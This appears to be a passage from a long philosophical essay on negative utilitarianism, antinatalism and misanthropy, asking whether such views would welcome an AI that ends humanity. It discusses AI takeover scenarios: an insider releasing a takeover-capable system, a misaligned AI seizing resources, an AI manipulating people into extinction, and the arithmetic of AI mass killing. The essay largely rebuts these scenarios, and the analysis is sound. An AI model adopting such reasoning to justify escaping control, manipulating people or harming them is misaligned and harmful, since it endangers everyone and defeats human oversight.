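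The Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius had raised the objection in 1955 against his own view. He could not see how all the beauty in the world could counterbalance a child slowly tormented to death. His view counts against Ord's remark that, to the best of Ord's knowledge, no mainstream philosopher has ever supported negative utilitarianism, at least if lexical-threshold views are classed as negative utilitarian, as Ord himself classes them.

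### Killing everyone to make room for happier beings

Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, accepts that negative utilitarianism can require killing everyone. Critics often use Smart's objection as a reason to prefer classical utilitarianism, but Knutsson argues that classical utilitarianism can require killing everyone too.

He starts by collecting cases in which each theory implies that killing everyone is right. For negative utilitarianism, besides the case of Smart's ruler, there is a paradise in which somebody will have one mild, brief pain, which painlessly killing everyone would prevent. For classical utilitarianism, there are three cases. In the first, the future will contain more suffering than happiness, so the reason for killing everyone is the same as for Smart's ruler. In the second, somebody can kill every sentient being on Earth and replace them with genetically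 modified animals, brains in vats or sentient machines that will have slightly more wellbeing in total. In the third, the Earth is already a paradise without any suffering, and the killer replaces everyone with slightly happier beings.

J. J. C. Smart wrote that a classical utilitarian would destroy the world only if he thought most beings were more miserable than happy. Knutsson points out that this is mistaken, because the theory compares total well-being after the killing with the total without it. It could therefore require killing everyone alive even if they were all happy.

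In the village example, replacement reverses the usual comparison. Suppose somebody can kill all ten people and put a larger group in their place, with 400 units of happiness and 60 of suffering. A classical utilitarian should kill the villagers, because the total would rise from +150 to +340. An absolute negative utilitarian should leave them alone, because suffering would rise from 30 units to 60. So should a weak negative utilitarian with *k* at 10, because the weighted total would fall from −120 to −200. The two negative utilitarian conclusions hold only if the killer has to replace the villagers. If the killer could simply empty the village, both negative utilitarians would choose that.

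The philosopher Dale Jamieson wrote in 1984 that many philosophers had rejected classical utilitarianism partly because it seemed to justify such replacement. Knutsson finds that the academic literature has barely mentioned this objection since, while authors still cite the world-destruction argument against negative utilitarianism.

A classical utilitarian could answer that replacement is less objectionable than destruction. Knutsson disagrees, for two main reasons. He thinks we already accept some killing that prevents worse harm, such as putting down a sick animal or shooting someone who is about to attack the public, but few people think creating new happiness justifies killing. He also thinks less would be lost than people suppose, because most sentient beings fare terribly. He cites two experts' ratings of the lives of American farm animals on a scale from −10 to 10. They rated caged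 hens −8 and −7, but one rated chickens raised for meat 3 and the other −8.

The comparison with accepted killing is weaker than it looks. The sick animal is better off dead and the attacker creates the danger, whereas Smart's ruler kills billions of people who threaten nobody and mostly want to live. Replacement, unlike destruction, also leaves a future with beings who are glad to exist. Parfit and other further-loss theorists think an empty future is the worst part of extinction, so they could reasonably find the ruler's act worse than the replacer's. Knutsson deliberately concentrates on the act of killing, so he says little about their view.

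A defender of either theory might say that killing everyone would never be best in practice. Knutsson thinks this defence is about equally promising for both. Negative utilitarians have reason for caution because if only humans died, wild animals would have more room to live and suffer, with nobody left to help them, and if all sentient life died, it could evolve again. Nuclear war probably would not kill everyone, and advanced AI, the likeliest means, might create many more sentient beings than it killed. Classical utilitarians also have reason for caution, because a botched attempt to replace existing beings could forfeit an enormous amount of happiness.

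The other common defence is that good utilitarians should train themselves never to consider such acts, because people who consider murder usually do harm. Knutsson replies that killing everyone would still be right in the rare cases where it produced the best result. It might even be best for a few people, such as a president or dictator, to stay prepared to do it. In any case, the defence helps both theories equally.

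According to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson's “Against Negative Utilitarianism”*, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, a critic of negative utilitarianism, grants that many common objections to it have counterparts that apply to classical utilitarianism, and so give little reason to choose one theory over the other. He looks for new counterexamples that don't have classical counterparts. The reply tries to show that these also have classical counterparts, and that the classical versions are worse.

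Knutsson compares two theories that judge acts by their results. Anyone who thinks it wrong to kill innocent people whatever the results can reject both, and his own view is close to this. In *My moral view*, Knutsson (2023) declines to adopt any overarching theory and criticises people who excuse a theory's monstrous implication on the ground that every theory has some. He says that nobody has to pick a theory if they are all that bad.

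Knutsson thinks no world could be better than an empty one, but he declines to call an empty world good because he distrusts absolute terms of value. In his view, things can be better or worse than one another, and they can have flaws, but nothing can be better than flawless. Making someone happier means reducing their boredom, loneliness or pain, so a person with no problems would be no better off than if they felt nothing. If he is right, happiness in the formula is always zero, so the size of *k* makes no difference to any ranking, and classical and negative utilitarians agree about everything. Most people, however, would say that they have had experiences that were more than the absence of trouble.

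An empty world can seem better on less extreme assumptions too. Knutsson (2016), in *How Could an Empty World Be Better than a Populated One?*, notes that a person could think most lives are worth living and still believe that nothing can make up for the torture that will almost certainly occur in the near future. He rules out violence but thinks it fine to argue that people should stop having children. Häyry, who defends an argument for antinatalism based on upbringing, revises negative utilitarianism in *Exit Duty Generator* (2023) so that it concerns the frustration of needs, to avoid a duty to end all sentient life.

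### Replacement by blissful machines

Replacement has become a practical worry because some people can imagine using AI to bring it about. The classical utilitarian Torbjörn Tännsjö has asked readers to picture a starry sky in which every light is a blissful robot, and to rejoice that such beings may one day take our place. Knutsson, who translates the passage, notes that Tännsjö may have a peaceful and gradual handover in mind.

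*Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest essay published in September on the website AI Frontiers, treats such hopes as a danger. It is about total utilitarians, who want the largest possible sum of pleasure minus suffering. If AI systems could feel far more pleasure than people from the same amount of electricity, total utilitarians should want AI to have the resources, even if that meant the end of humanity. The essay cites a paper by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom that considers giving such beings 99.99% of resources and people 0.01%. It also reports an estimate by Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior.

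The writers concede that perhaps none of the people they name want humanity to die out. They worry about what these people would do when faced with hard choices. For example, if the public voted to keep humans in control, a utilitarian at an AI company might still release a system able to take over, believing that it would create more happiness. The writers want the US government to block utilitarian influence on AI development.

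This is again the case Knutsson calls Suboptimal Earth, in which everyone on Earth is replaced by beings with more wellbeing, and the philosophical point is sound. The evidence about which views people actually hold is weaker. Critch's figure is one person's estimate, and much of the rest consists of personal and professional ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. Those ties do not show whether someone is a utilitarian, or of what kind. Ord wrote his 2013 essay because some of his friends in the movement were negative utilitarians.

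The argument also does not carry over to suffering-focused people, whom AI Frontiers does not discuss. A galaxy of blissful machines is tempting only to someone who counts new happiness as a large gain. Under absolute negative utilitarianism, such a galaxy is worth exactly as much as an empty one, and less if even one machine suffers. If *k* is large but finite, a small share of suffering machines is enough to cancel the bliss of the others. Suffering-focused people might accept extinction for a different reason, the same one Smart's ruler has, which is to prevent future suffering. Whether that reason could justify building a dangerous AI depends on what the AI would do once people were gone.

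### A depth of suffering that nothing outweighs

The objections so far might suggest keeping *k* finite, but Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, shows that this is harder than it sounds. He derives the lexical-threshold view, which he does not endorse, from claims that many people who have never heard of it would accept.

He divides lives into those worth living and those not worth living, and pays special attention to two kinds of life that are not. A tortured life consists of extreme agony from beginning to end. A barely bad life falls just short of being worth living. The argument then runs as follows:

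1. A large enough number of tortured lives, say ten billion, is worse than any number of barely bad lives.
2. It follows that a single tortured life is worse than any number of barely bad lives. Suppose instead that one tortured life were no worse than a thousand barely bad ones. Then two would be no worse than two thousand, and ten billion would be no worse than ten trillion, which contradicts step 1.
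3. However many happy lives one adds to a population, adding enough barely bad lives along with them makes things worse overall.
4. By step 2, one tortured life is worse than all of those barely bad lives put together. So adding the happy lives along with one tortured life also makes things worse, no matter how many happy lives there are or how happy they are.

Steps 1 and 3 are the substantive premises. The rest of the argument assumes only that any two populations can be compared; that if one is at least as good as a second, and the second at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third; and that adding the same people to both populations does not change how they rank.

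The conclusion seems to favour extinction, since future generations will almost certainly include somebody whose life is bad enough. Mogensen thinks this is less damaging than Smart's objection, for two reasons. The threshold could be set at suffering so extreme that perhaps nobody will ever reach it. The conclusion also only ranks populations, so it doesn't settle what anybody ought to do. People may have strong reasons to preserve humanity that do not come from adding up lives.

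Mogensen also doubts that our reactions to stories support the conclusion directly. In Ursula Le Guin's "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas", a joyful city depends on the misery of one child in a locked room, and some citizens leave when they learn of it. Readers who admire them may think that no amount of joy could outweigh the child's suffering. Mogensen suggests that they object instead to the city's use of the child. When he imagines the child in a far-off country, suffering for unrelated reasons, he no longer feels that the city should give up its happiness to rescue her.

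Each way of avoiding the conclusion has drawbacks. Giving up the second assumption would allow circular rankings, which Mogensen cannot take seriously. If adding the same people to both populations could change their ranking, the case for having children today might depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. Dropping the assumption that any two populations can be compared is more plausible, but it helps little. It blocks step 2, but the argument still shows that some larger number of tortured lives, such as ten billion, cannot be outweighed. On one estimate, the expected number of future people is 10²⁸, so ten billion tortured lives would be one in every billion billion.

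Mogensen's and Ord's arguments conflict over step 1. Ord's series of pains implies that agony is only finitely many times worse than a pinprick. By the same reasoning, enough barely bad lives would be worse than ten billion lives of unbroken torture. Many philosophers find this conclusion repugnant, and step 1 denies it. Someone who wants happiness to be able to outweigh any suffering can accept Ord's conclusion and give up step 1. Those who find his conclusion unbelievable must give up step 3 or accept that some suffering cannot be compensated for.

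Rejecting step 3 means holding that some lives are so good that they justify any number of barely bad ones. One theory with this result gives each life two scores, one for what is deep and important, such as autonomy and meaning, and one for trivial pleasures and pains. A gain in the deep score takes priority over any amount of triviality. Whether step 3 holds matters most for animals, because they vastly outnumber people and many die soon after birth. If those short lives are slightly bad on balance and step 3 is true, Mogensen thinks their number could easily make the world worse than nothing, but if step 3 is false, the best human lives might make up for all of them.

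## Misanthropy and despair over human cruelty

Misanthropes also dwell on the suffering of animals, but they care who causes it. Nobody blames a lion for killing a zebra, but misanthropes blame humankind for keeping hens in cages because the people who do it could stop.

This complaint differs from Benatar's complaint about the quality of life. Ian James Kidd, a philosopher at the University of Nottingham, explains the difference in *Why Misanthropy?* (Kidd and Morgan, 2023), a published conversation. A pessimist thinks that deep features of existence, such as suffering and death, rule out happiness, whereas a misanthrope objects to human vices. Either view could be true without the other, since the world could be dreadful even if people were good, and people could be awful even if life had a point.

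### A verdict on humankind

Dictionaries define misanthropy as hatred of mankind, and the few philosophers who discuss it have mostly done the same. Kidd (2021), in *Varieties of Philosophical Misanthropy*, rejects this definition and uses the word for a moral verdict on humankind "as it has come to be". Some misanthropes feel hatred, others sadness or despair, and Buddhist misanthropes regard hatred itself as a vice. A misanthrope can also make exceptions for individuals. Jonathan Swift wrote that he detested "that animal called man" but heartily loved John, Peter and Thomas.

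Kidd builds on the philosopher David E. Cooper, whose 2018 book *Animals and Misanthropy* argues for the misanthropic verdict on humanity from the way people treat animals. A list of vices is not enough to support this verdict, because a critic can accept the whole list but blame the vices on a few monsters, or on unusual times such as civil wars. Cooper therefore has to show that the failings are ubiquitous, meaning found almost everywhere in human life, and entrenched, meaning that a little moral effort would not remove them. Cheap chicken is a good example of both, because millions of ordinary shoppers, hardly any of them cruel, pay for a cruel system.

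The historian Rutger Bregman is more hopeful, arguing that most people are decent deep down. Part of his evidence is that soldiers in most battles of the last 200 years were reluctant to shoot at the enemy. Kidd replies that people have worked hard to overcome this reluctance, with weapons that kill from further away and propaganda that likens the enemy to vermin. He adds that Bregman could be right about human nature without refuting misanthropes, who condemn the way people live now and don't need a theory of human nature to do so.

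That is a good answer to Bregman, but it makes extinction harder to argue for. If the failings come from habits and institutions, changing them might improve people's conduct. A misanthrope who wants humanity to end also has to argue that people will never change enough, or will do too much damage before they do.

### Withdrawal, reform, accommodation and attack

Kidd describes four main ways of living with a misanthropic verdict. Kant named two of them, the Enemy and the Fugitive.

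- The Enemy of Mankind hates people for their wickedness and plots violence against them, or looks forward to a disaster that will do the job.
- The Fugitive from Mankind fears human violence, or fears becoming corrupt, and retreats to a monastery or some other isolated place.
- The Activist tries to reform human life on a large scale. Kidd's example is Confucius, who taught, advised rulers and promoted the old rituals, and who sometimes despaired of all of it.
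- The Quietist doubts that reform will work, lives modestly among other people, and does small acts of kindness. Kidd's example is the Daoist philosopher Zhuangzi, and Cooper is a Quietist too.

Few of these people need want humanity to end. Cooper rejects programmes of extinction, including Benatar's voluntary one, as nihilistic, too radical and unrealistic.

Kidd has put the wish for extinction under two different headings. In the 2021 article, his discussion of the Enemy includes members of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement who welcome humanity's destruction. In Daily Philosophy's *Better for Us if You Leave Now*, a review of a book on extinction, he calls the demand for extinction a very radical form of Activism. Both classifications can be right, since some people hope for a meteor and others hope to persuade everyone to stop having children. Only the first group has an obvious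 reason to welcome an AI that kills everyone.

Quietists have a good argument against trying to build such an AI. Kidd reports their view that big moral projects tend to backfire, because nobody can see how a whole society works, and that such projects encourage vanity and recklessness in the people who run them. Building a superintelligence to rid the world of human vice would be among the largest moral projects possible, and the people in charge would have the same failings that the misanthrope condemns in everyone else.

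Many misanthropes never settle on one response. Kidd calls this the misanthropic predicament, a painful swing between rage, longing to escape and hope of reform. Someone in this state might wish for a giant meteor one day and campaign against factory farming the next, so Reddit posts asking for a meteor are weak evidence of how many people really want everyone dead.

### Benatar's argument from the harm people do

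Benatar's asymmetry concerns the harm of existence to the person who exists. He has a separate argument about the harm that a new person does to others. Benatar (2015), in *The Misanthropic Argument for Anti-natalism*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. People have a presumptive duty not to create new members of a species that causes, and will probably go on causing, vast pain, suffering and death.
2. Humans are such a species.
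3. So people have a presumptive duty not to create new humans.

A presumptive duty is one that a good enough reason can override. The duty in the first premise is only to refrain from creating dangerous beings oneself. It does not require killing existing members of the species or stopping others from breeding, and it applies even if some members are harmless.

For the second premise, Benatar cites the hundreds of millions of people who have died in mass killings, and how readily people obey orders to hurt one another. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also estimated that people kill over 63 billion land animals a year for food, and about 103.6 billion aquatic animals for food and other uses. Another 5 billion sea creatures die in nets meant for something else, and researchers experiment on at least 115 million animals. These figures date from 2015. DiGiovanni's figure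 for land animals in 2020, about 70 billion, suggests that the total has not fallen. Benatar also cites pollution, global warming and the destruction of rainforests.

The obvious reply is that people also do good. Benatar thinks the good would have to make up for the harm to people, animals and the environment, and he doubts that saving two lives makes up for one murder. He also refuses to count benefits to future generations, who would not exist if people did their duty not to have children. But harms to future generations would not happen either, so he should leave those out too. The argument would then rest on the harm that new people do to animals and to people already alive. If he counts the harms but not the benefits, he seems to be relying on his asymmetry again, and a reader who rejected the first argument has reason to reject this part of the second.

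This objection does not defeat the part of the argument about animals. Benatar estimates that an average meat eater consumes at least 1,690 animals in a lifetime. Parents who plan to raise their child vegan could say the figure does not apply, though they cannot be sure what the child will eat as an adult.

Another limit of the misanthropic argument is that, unlike the asymmetry, it depends on how people behave. Under the asymmetry, it is wrong to create even a child who would harm no one and whose life would be blissful apart from one pinprick. The misanthropic argument supports not having children now, but if people stopped causing harm on a vast scale, it would give humanity no reason to die out.

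### Applying the first premise to AI

Benatar defends the first premise by arguing that if some people bred a new kind of animal as destructive as humans, others would widely condemn them. The comparison works just as well with an AI system in place of the animal, because the breeders do wrong by creating something likely to cause vast harm, whether or not it has a body or parents. Anyone who uses Benatar's argument to condemn having children should also condemn developers who build an AI likely to kill people and animals in large numbers.

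Humans have a long record of harm, while the harm from a misaligned superintelligence is still only predicted. This weakens the comparison but does not defeat it, because Benatar's premise is about what a being is likely to do. The disagreement is over how likely a given system is to cause a catastrophe, which people who worry about AI already debate.

A more serious misanthropic reply is that the duty is only presumptive, and that preventing the harm humans do may be a good enough reason to override it. By Benatar's figures, people kill about 167 billion animals a year. If an AI killed all eight billion people and then left animals in peace, within about 18 days it would have spared more animals than it had killed people. Even if a human death were a thousand times worse than an animal's, the animal deaths prevented would balance the human deaths after 48 years.

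The calculation assumes that the AI would leave animals in peace, but a misanthrope who built a system to protect animals, and got a misaligned one, could not count on it to protect them. The calculation also assumes that sparing animals later could make up for murdering eight billion people, a view that Benatar, who condemns killing, does not share.

If the first premise is right and people are as destructive as Benatar believes, a powerful AI that did whatever they wanted would help them cause more harm. A consistent misanthrope would therefore worry about AI that serves people as they are, as well as about AI that escapes their control.

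### May on extinction as a tragedy

Todd May, then a philosopher at Clemson University, tentatively suggests in *Would Human Extinction Be a Tragedy?* (*New York Times*, December 2018) that human extinction would be a tragedy and might also be a good thing.

May compares humanity to tragic characters in the theatre, such as Oedipus and Lear, who do something badly wrong but keep the audience's sympathy. In May's account, humanity's wrongs are climate change, factory farming and the spread of people into ecosystems that would otherwise be intact. Other animals kill too, but none on anything like this scale, and May sees no reason to expect people to do less of it soon. Humanity keeps our sympathy because only humans bring art, science and a certain kind of wonder to the planet.

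May argues that people pursue art and science because they think them good, so the world would lose something good if they ended, even with nobody left to miss them. He therefore agrees with the further-loss theorists, but he thinks the loss may be worth accepting.

To compare the loss with the suffering of animals, May asks how many people it would be right to sacrifice to preserve the works of Shakespeare, and answers that even one innocent person would be too many. He also doubts that many of us would seriously consider saving the art in the Louvre from a bomb instead of several visitors. If a few human lives outweigh great art, he argues, the suffering that people cause to animals must outweigh it too, unless animals count for almost nothing compared with humans.

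The Shakespeare case is weak evidence. People may refuse the sacrifice because they think it wrong to use a person that way, much as Mogensen suggested that readers of "Omelas" object to the use of the child. The Louvre case is better evidence because the rescuers use nobody. But neither case includes the lives of people who are glad to be alive, which many would consider the main point in humanity's favor. May addresses this in his later book, *Should We Go Extinct?*, where he counts human happiness and then subtracts the suffering people inflict.

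Kidd, reviewing the book, doubts that a tally is necessary. Following Cooper, he says we can condemn cruelty to animals without comparing it to anybody's happiness. He also thinks May's praise of human abilities strengthens the charge, since only creatures able to reason and cooperate could run a factory farm, and only creatures with moral understanding could know it was wrong. These arguments are enough to condemn humankind, but not to show that the world would be better without people, which requires a comparison.

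Current Affairs' *Against Human Extinction* (2018) answers May bluntly that people could stop destroying the world. May's book allows for this. Kidd reads it as answering the question in its title with yes if people go on as they are, and no if they manage to live more fairly and sustainably. Kidd is pessimistic that people will change, and he agrees with May that the suffering they cause to animals has grown over time.

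May does not ask anyone now alive to die. He says that demanding this would cause great suffering to people with much to lose, while a person who is never born loses nothing. He also looks for a way for humanity to end itself without harming animals and nature. He rules out nuclear war for this reason, but thinks a pandemic that killed only humans might qualify.

### The Earth after a takeover

Some environmentalists would welcome an Earth without people for its own sake. *im disgusted to be human* (2026), an advice column, describes the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, which wants everyone to stop having children so that humanity gradually dies out and the planet recovers. The column also says that hostility to humanity has tended to return at times of catastrophe, including the Black Death and the atomic age.

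The movement wants a healthy Earth, so it would welcome wild animals having more room, which worries negative utilitarians. It would consider a lifeless Earth the worst possible result.

*Humanity Does Not Strike Back*, in The New Atlantis, reviews Adam Kirsch's *The Revolt Against Humanity*, a 2023 book that pairs radical environmentalists with transhumanists, who want to use technology to remake or replace human beings. Kirsch finds that both groups expect humanity as we know it to end and think it should, but they want very different things afterwards. The transhumanist Hans Moravec predicted that robots and AI systems would spread through the universe and turn matter, "dead or alive", into the material they need for computing. Moravec seems to have expected them to simulate the natural world they had absorbed, but the reviewer sees no reason why they would.

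A misaligned AI could destroy animals without disliking them. Its reason for taking resources from people would also apply to forests, since they stand on land that could hold solar panels. People have a selfish reason to look after the living world, because they need breathable air, crops and a tolerable climate. An AI with its own factories would need power and cooling instead, so it would lack even that weak restraint.

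Some takeovers might turn out well for wildlife. The AI might have goals that need few resources, move most of its work into space, or kill everyone and then break down. In those cases, forests would grow back over abandoned farmland and nobody would breed chickens for slaughter. But an AI that took cities and power stations for their resources would probably take the resources in wild areas too. Environmentalists who expect an AI to wipe out humanity for resources should therefore be less confident that it would leave a green Earth.

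### Whether humanity deserves to end

Even if extinction would help no one, a person could still argue that humanity deserves it. May sets this question aside in his essay, but in the book he suggests that extinction could be "a proper retribution". He imagines a world congress of animals that might condemn humans to the fate they are imposing on many other species. The argument has some force if wrongdoers deserve punishment in proportion to what they have done, since humans have wiped out species.

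But "humanity" includes babies, enslaved people, and people who have spent their lives protecting animals. Kidd points out that industrial cruelty and environmental damage are worst in rich countries, although he notes May's view that poorer countries tend to copy them.

Philosophers who defend misanthropy raise a further objection to retribution. Norlock (2021), in *Misanthropy and Misanthropes*, agrees with Cooper that condemning humanity does not reduce to blaming individual people. Many evils belong to institutions and practices, and we cannot simply blame the individuals involved for them. This helps explain how a misanthrope can condemn humankind and still love individual people. It also means that if nobody is individually to blame for the whole of factory farming, nobody deserves to die for the whole of it.

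A defender of retribution might say that extinction punishes the species, as a court might punish a company by dissolving it. But the company's employees survive. The nearest equivalent for a species is for everyone to stop having children, and it would be odd to call that a punishment if they all chose it freely.

An AI takeover would not be a punishment for human cruelty, because punishment is a response to wrongdoing. An AI that killed people for the atoms in their bodies would kill vegans as readily as butchers. It might well also kill the animals that people have mistreated.

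### Contempt for humanity in technology culture

Disgust with humanity can also lead people to want something better in its place. The Vox interview *How to fall in love with humanity again* (17 May 2026) is with Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh. The interviewer suggests that distaste for humanity now motivates transhumanists as well as old-fashioned misanthropes, and asks Vallor why.

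Vallor thinks that digital technology has left people busier, lonelier and less able to trust one another. She says some people treat contempt for humanity as enlightened and humanism as a romantic attachment to the past, instead of asking what caused these problems. She admits that humanists used to wrongly deny that other living things could have feelings or intelligence, and she sees how easily people who have corrected that mistake can go too far. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (Vallor, 2024), she had already objected that talk of "superhuman" AI implicitly erases what matters most about being human.

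Vallor calls anti-humanism a symptom of a malaise in society. Kidd dislikes this sort of diagnosis and criticises Bregman for describing misanthropy as a clinical symptom, because this treats a reasoned judgement as an illness. Vallor's version is milder because she locates the illness in society. But even if loneliness explains why more people now despise humanity, the misanthrope's evidence about how humans treat animals is just as good as before.

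The overlap between the two groups is also easy to exaggerate. In *The penalty of Adams*, a review of Kirsch's book and one other, Ćirković (2026) calls the symmetry between transhumanism and antihumanism false. On 28 May Vox followed up the interview with *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), about the successionists, who hope that something superior will replace humanity. A misanthrope of the kind Kidd describes has a particular reason to doubt that the replacement would be superior. If greed and cruelty run through human institutions, they also run through the companies that build AI, which train their systems largely on human writing and sell them to flawed people.

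### Who would repair the damage

Kidd's review of May's book asks whether humans should stay to repair at least some of what they have done. The blog Delight Springs (2026), also discussing May's book, asks whether we owe it to the future of life to stick around and clean up the mess. Humans are the only agents we know of who could do this deliberately. Vox's interviewer makes the related complaint, in the introduction to the Vallor interview, that hating humanity lets people off too easily because it expects nothing of them.

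Kidd's own reservation, a fair one, is that people have been keener to cause damage than to repair it. A misanthrope can add that much of the damage would heal without help once people were gone. Fish stocks, for example, would recover if nobody fished. But other problems need people to act, because no other species can secure a nuclear waste store or treat a disease in wild animals. If people died out tomorrow, nobody would be left to shut down reactors safely.

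The case for staying therefore depends partly on whether people will take up the work, and the record so far is poor. But people can postpone the choice. If they decide in a century that humanity is beyond reform, they could still stop having children then, though they would do more harm in the meantime, and the harm to animals would be enormous. After an AI takeover nobody could reconsider, and any repairs would depend on whether the AI's goals happened to require them.

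## Whether it matters that people die out or are killed

Someone who thinks the world would be better without people need not welcome an AI that kills them, because how people go extinct might matter more than the result. Benatar thinks it does. He accepts dying-extinction, in which people stop having children and the last generation dies naturally, but rejects killing-extinction, in which somebody or something kills people until none are left.

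### Lives worth starting and lives worth continuing

Benatar's distinction rests on his view that a life not worth starting may still be worth continuing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that these are separate judgements. People deciding whether to go on living are judging lives they already have, while a couple deciding whether to have a child are judging the life of somebody who does not exist.

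The standards for starting a life and for ending one differ because only those who exist have interests. A couple might decide against having a child because their child would inherit a painful disease, without thinking that their neighbour, who has the same disease, would be better off dead. The neighbour has friends, plans and a wish to see next year. A child who is never conceived has none of these, so the couple take nothing from it.

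Benatar's view of abortion indicates that he thinks interests begin when a foetus becomes able to feel, which he believes is probably at around 28 to 30 weeks. He thinks abortion before then is morally required because it stops a sentient being from coming into existence, though he does not think the law should require it. Once the foetus can feel, it has at least a rudimentary interest in living, which anyone who wants to end its life has to weigh, and an adult's interest is much stronger.

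Handfield argues in *A good exit* that death also harms the people who die if they would otherwise have gone on to enjoy enough benefits without too many harms, even if they are not around to notice the loss. Benatar goes further in his 2017 book *The Human Predicament*, arguing that death is bad partly because it annihilates the person, apart from any pleasures it deprives them of. Since everyone who comes into existence will die, he sees the harm of death as another reason not to create people.

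### Does antinatalism lead to promortalism?

Promortalism is the view that death is better than continuing to live. If antinatalism implied it, Benatar's objection to killing would be much weaker, because killing people would benefit them.

The strongest argument that Benatar's view implies dying is better than living applies his asymmetry to death. Dying spares people the pain they would have had. It also prevents the pleasure they would have had, but according to the asymmetry, missing pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it, and the dead no longer exist. Dying would then have an advantage over living and no disadvantage, just as never existing did in the case of the Lucky Child. Rafe McGregor and Ema Sullivan-Bissett argued in a 2012 paper, "Better No Longer to Be", that Benatar cannot avoid this conclusion.

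Benatar replies that death deprives the person who was alive and would have had those pleasures, whereas nobody is deprived when a child is never conceived. Epicurus would object that the dead person is not there either when the loss occurs, and if Benatar accepted that, the two cases would look the same. But most people think that a woman who dies painlessly in her sleep at 25 has lost decades of life, whether or not she still exists. Benatar can say that a loss needs a victim, and that anyone who has existed can be one. Restricting victims to people who have existed is not arbitrary, so the asymmetry alone does not lead to promortalism.

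Benatar's argument about the quality of life creates a bigger problem for him. If even the best lives are very bad, most people's remaining years may hold more harm than benefit, and on Handfield's account losing them would not be a net harm. Benatar has to say that annihilation and the frustration of a person's interest in living are bad enough to outweigh the net harm in those years. The worse he says lives are, the more weight he has to give to annihilation and that interest. Readers who think people are roughly right when they say their lives are good do not face this problem, because they think continuing to live benefits most people.

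Even if promortalism were true, it would not follow that anyone may kill anyone else. A doctor who thinks a patient would be better off dead still may not kill the patient against their will. Writers on extremism disagree about whether promortalists accept this. *Murder of the Universe?* (Pozzoli, 2025) describes them as opposing harm to others, whereas *Killing for Nothing* (Baumgartner, 2025) describes them as thinking it better for sentient beings to die sooner, "whether voluntarily or involuntarily". Only promortalists of the kind Baumgartner describes would have a reason to welcome an AI that killed people.

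Häyry tested Benatar's position with a story in which the last human alive is dying and shares a home with Marzipan, the last guinea pig. Marzipan is healthy and could live for some time, but without care her life would become miserable. Häyry expected Benatar to say that the person should painlessly kill her before dying. Benatar replied that killing her would be right if she were already suffering unspeakably, but that the prospect of a normal life for a significant period made the case harder. He also denied that the question had anything distinctively to do with antinatalism. Since he hesitates to kill one guinea pig that is certain to suffer, he would not approve of killing eight billion people who might.

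### Three ways an AI could end humanity

Suppose an AI ends humanity by killing everyone violently over a week, by killing everyone instantly and painlessly, or by persuading everyone to stop having children. The table shows how three people who think the world would be better without humans judge each case, leaving aside what the AI does afterwards.

| | Violent killing | Instant, painless killing | Persuasion |
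|---|---|---|---|
| Rights-based antinatalist | Wrong | Wrong | Acceptable if the AI is honest |
| Absolute negative utilitarian | Depends on how bad the week is | Best of the three | Worse than instant killing |
| Misanthrope | Wrong, unless the misanthrope hates people enough to want them dead | The same | Welcome to some |

A rights-based antinatalist thinks that people have a right not to be killed, and that killing them without pain or terror is still unacceptable because they have not agreed to die.

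In Torres's persuasion scenario, the superintelligence has a "superpower" of social manipulation, but Torres then supposes that it wins people over with good arguments, which is very different from manipulating them. Häyry, who calls his position voluntary extinctionism, rules out manipulation as well as coercion. If a system far cleverer than any human persuaded eight billion people to accept a view that very few now hold, a rights-based antinatalist would have good reason to suspect manipulation. Even an honest campaign would leave the last generation with the hardships that Benatar's phased extinction is meant to ease.

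The absolute negative utilitarian, like Smart's ruler, would choose the instant killing, because persuasion would let people live out their lives and suffer along the way. More surprisingly, the theory can also favor the week of violent killing over persuasion. If people have 40 years left on average and suffer one unit a day, persuasion leaves each of them with 14,600 units of suffering, so the violent week is worse only if each of its days is more than about 2,000 times as bad as an ordinary day. Torture might well be that bad, but many ways of dying would not be. Anyone who finds it obvious that honest persuasion is better than a massacre therefore has a reason to reject the absolute version of the theory.

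Misanthropes would disagree with one another. Cooper rejects extinction altogether, while Kidd's Enemy of Mankind might welcome even the violent week. Someone who mainly wants people to stop killing animals falls between the two, and would object to a slow ending because the killing would go on for longer. If the number of people fell steadily to zero over 120 years and they went on killing animals at the rate Benatar estimates, about ten trillion more animals would die. However, an AI able to persuade everyone to have no children could presumably also persuade them to stop eating meat, which would remove most of the difference between a slow ending and a quick one.

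Torres places most pro-extinctionists close to rights-based antinatalists, since they condemn violent killing and approve of honest persuasion. Torres discusses instant killing only in connection with equivalence views, but reports that many pro-extinctionists forbid any method that cuts lives short, which would include painless killing.

Older pessimists, who thought it would be better if nobody existed, also rejected killing, according to Truthdig's essay *The Bright Side of Extinction*. The Norwegian Peter Wessel Zapffe wanted people to stop having children. The 19th-century German philosopher Eduard von Hartmann thought culture would eventually discover a suitable way to end existence, but never said what it would be. His position is less peaceful than it sounds, because he wanted to end all life in the universe, and it is hard to see how anyone could do that with the consent of everyone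 affected.

The essay also suggests that people facing a catastrophe might take some comfort in the thought that wars, torture and child abuse would end with humanity. A pro-extinctionist could feel this comfort about an AI takeover and still do everything possible to stop it, just as a family can be relieved that death ended a relative's pain without wishing that someone had killed the relative.

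### Those who would accept killing

The Gaia Liberation Front is one of the few groups to call openly for killing everyone. It regards humanity as a cancer on the biosphere, and in a 1994 statement it urged a small number of radicals to use engineered diseases to exterminate humanity. The statement's subtitle, "A Modest Proposal", is also the title of Swift's satire about eating babies, so parts of the statement may be meant as provocation. Torres takes the statement at face value but considers the group a fringe exception.

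Efilism has more followers. The name is "life" spelled backwards, and Baumgartner reports that a YouTuber known as Inmendham supposedly coined it. Pozzoli dates the movement to the late 2000s and says it has existed almost entirely online, around a small number of influencers. Efilists want all sentient life to end because they think suffering is inseparable from it. Baumgartner, drawing on the extremism researcher Marc-André Argentino, distinguishes this from nihilism. Nihilists deny that anything has objective moral importance, whereas efilists think suffering is so important that there is a duty to end it.

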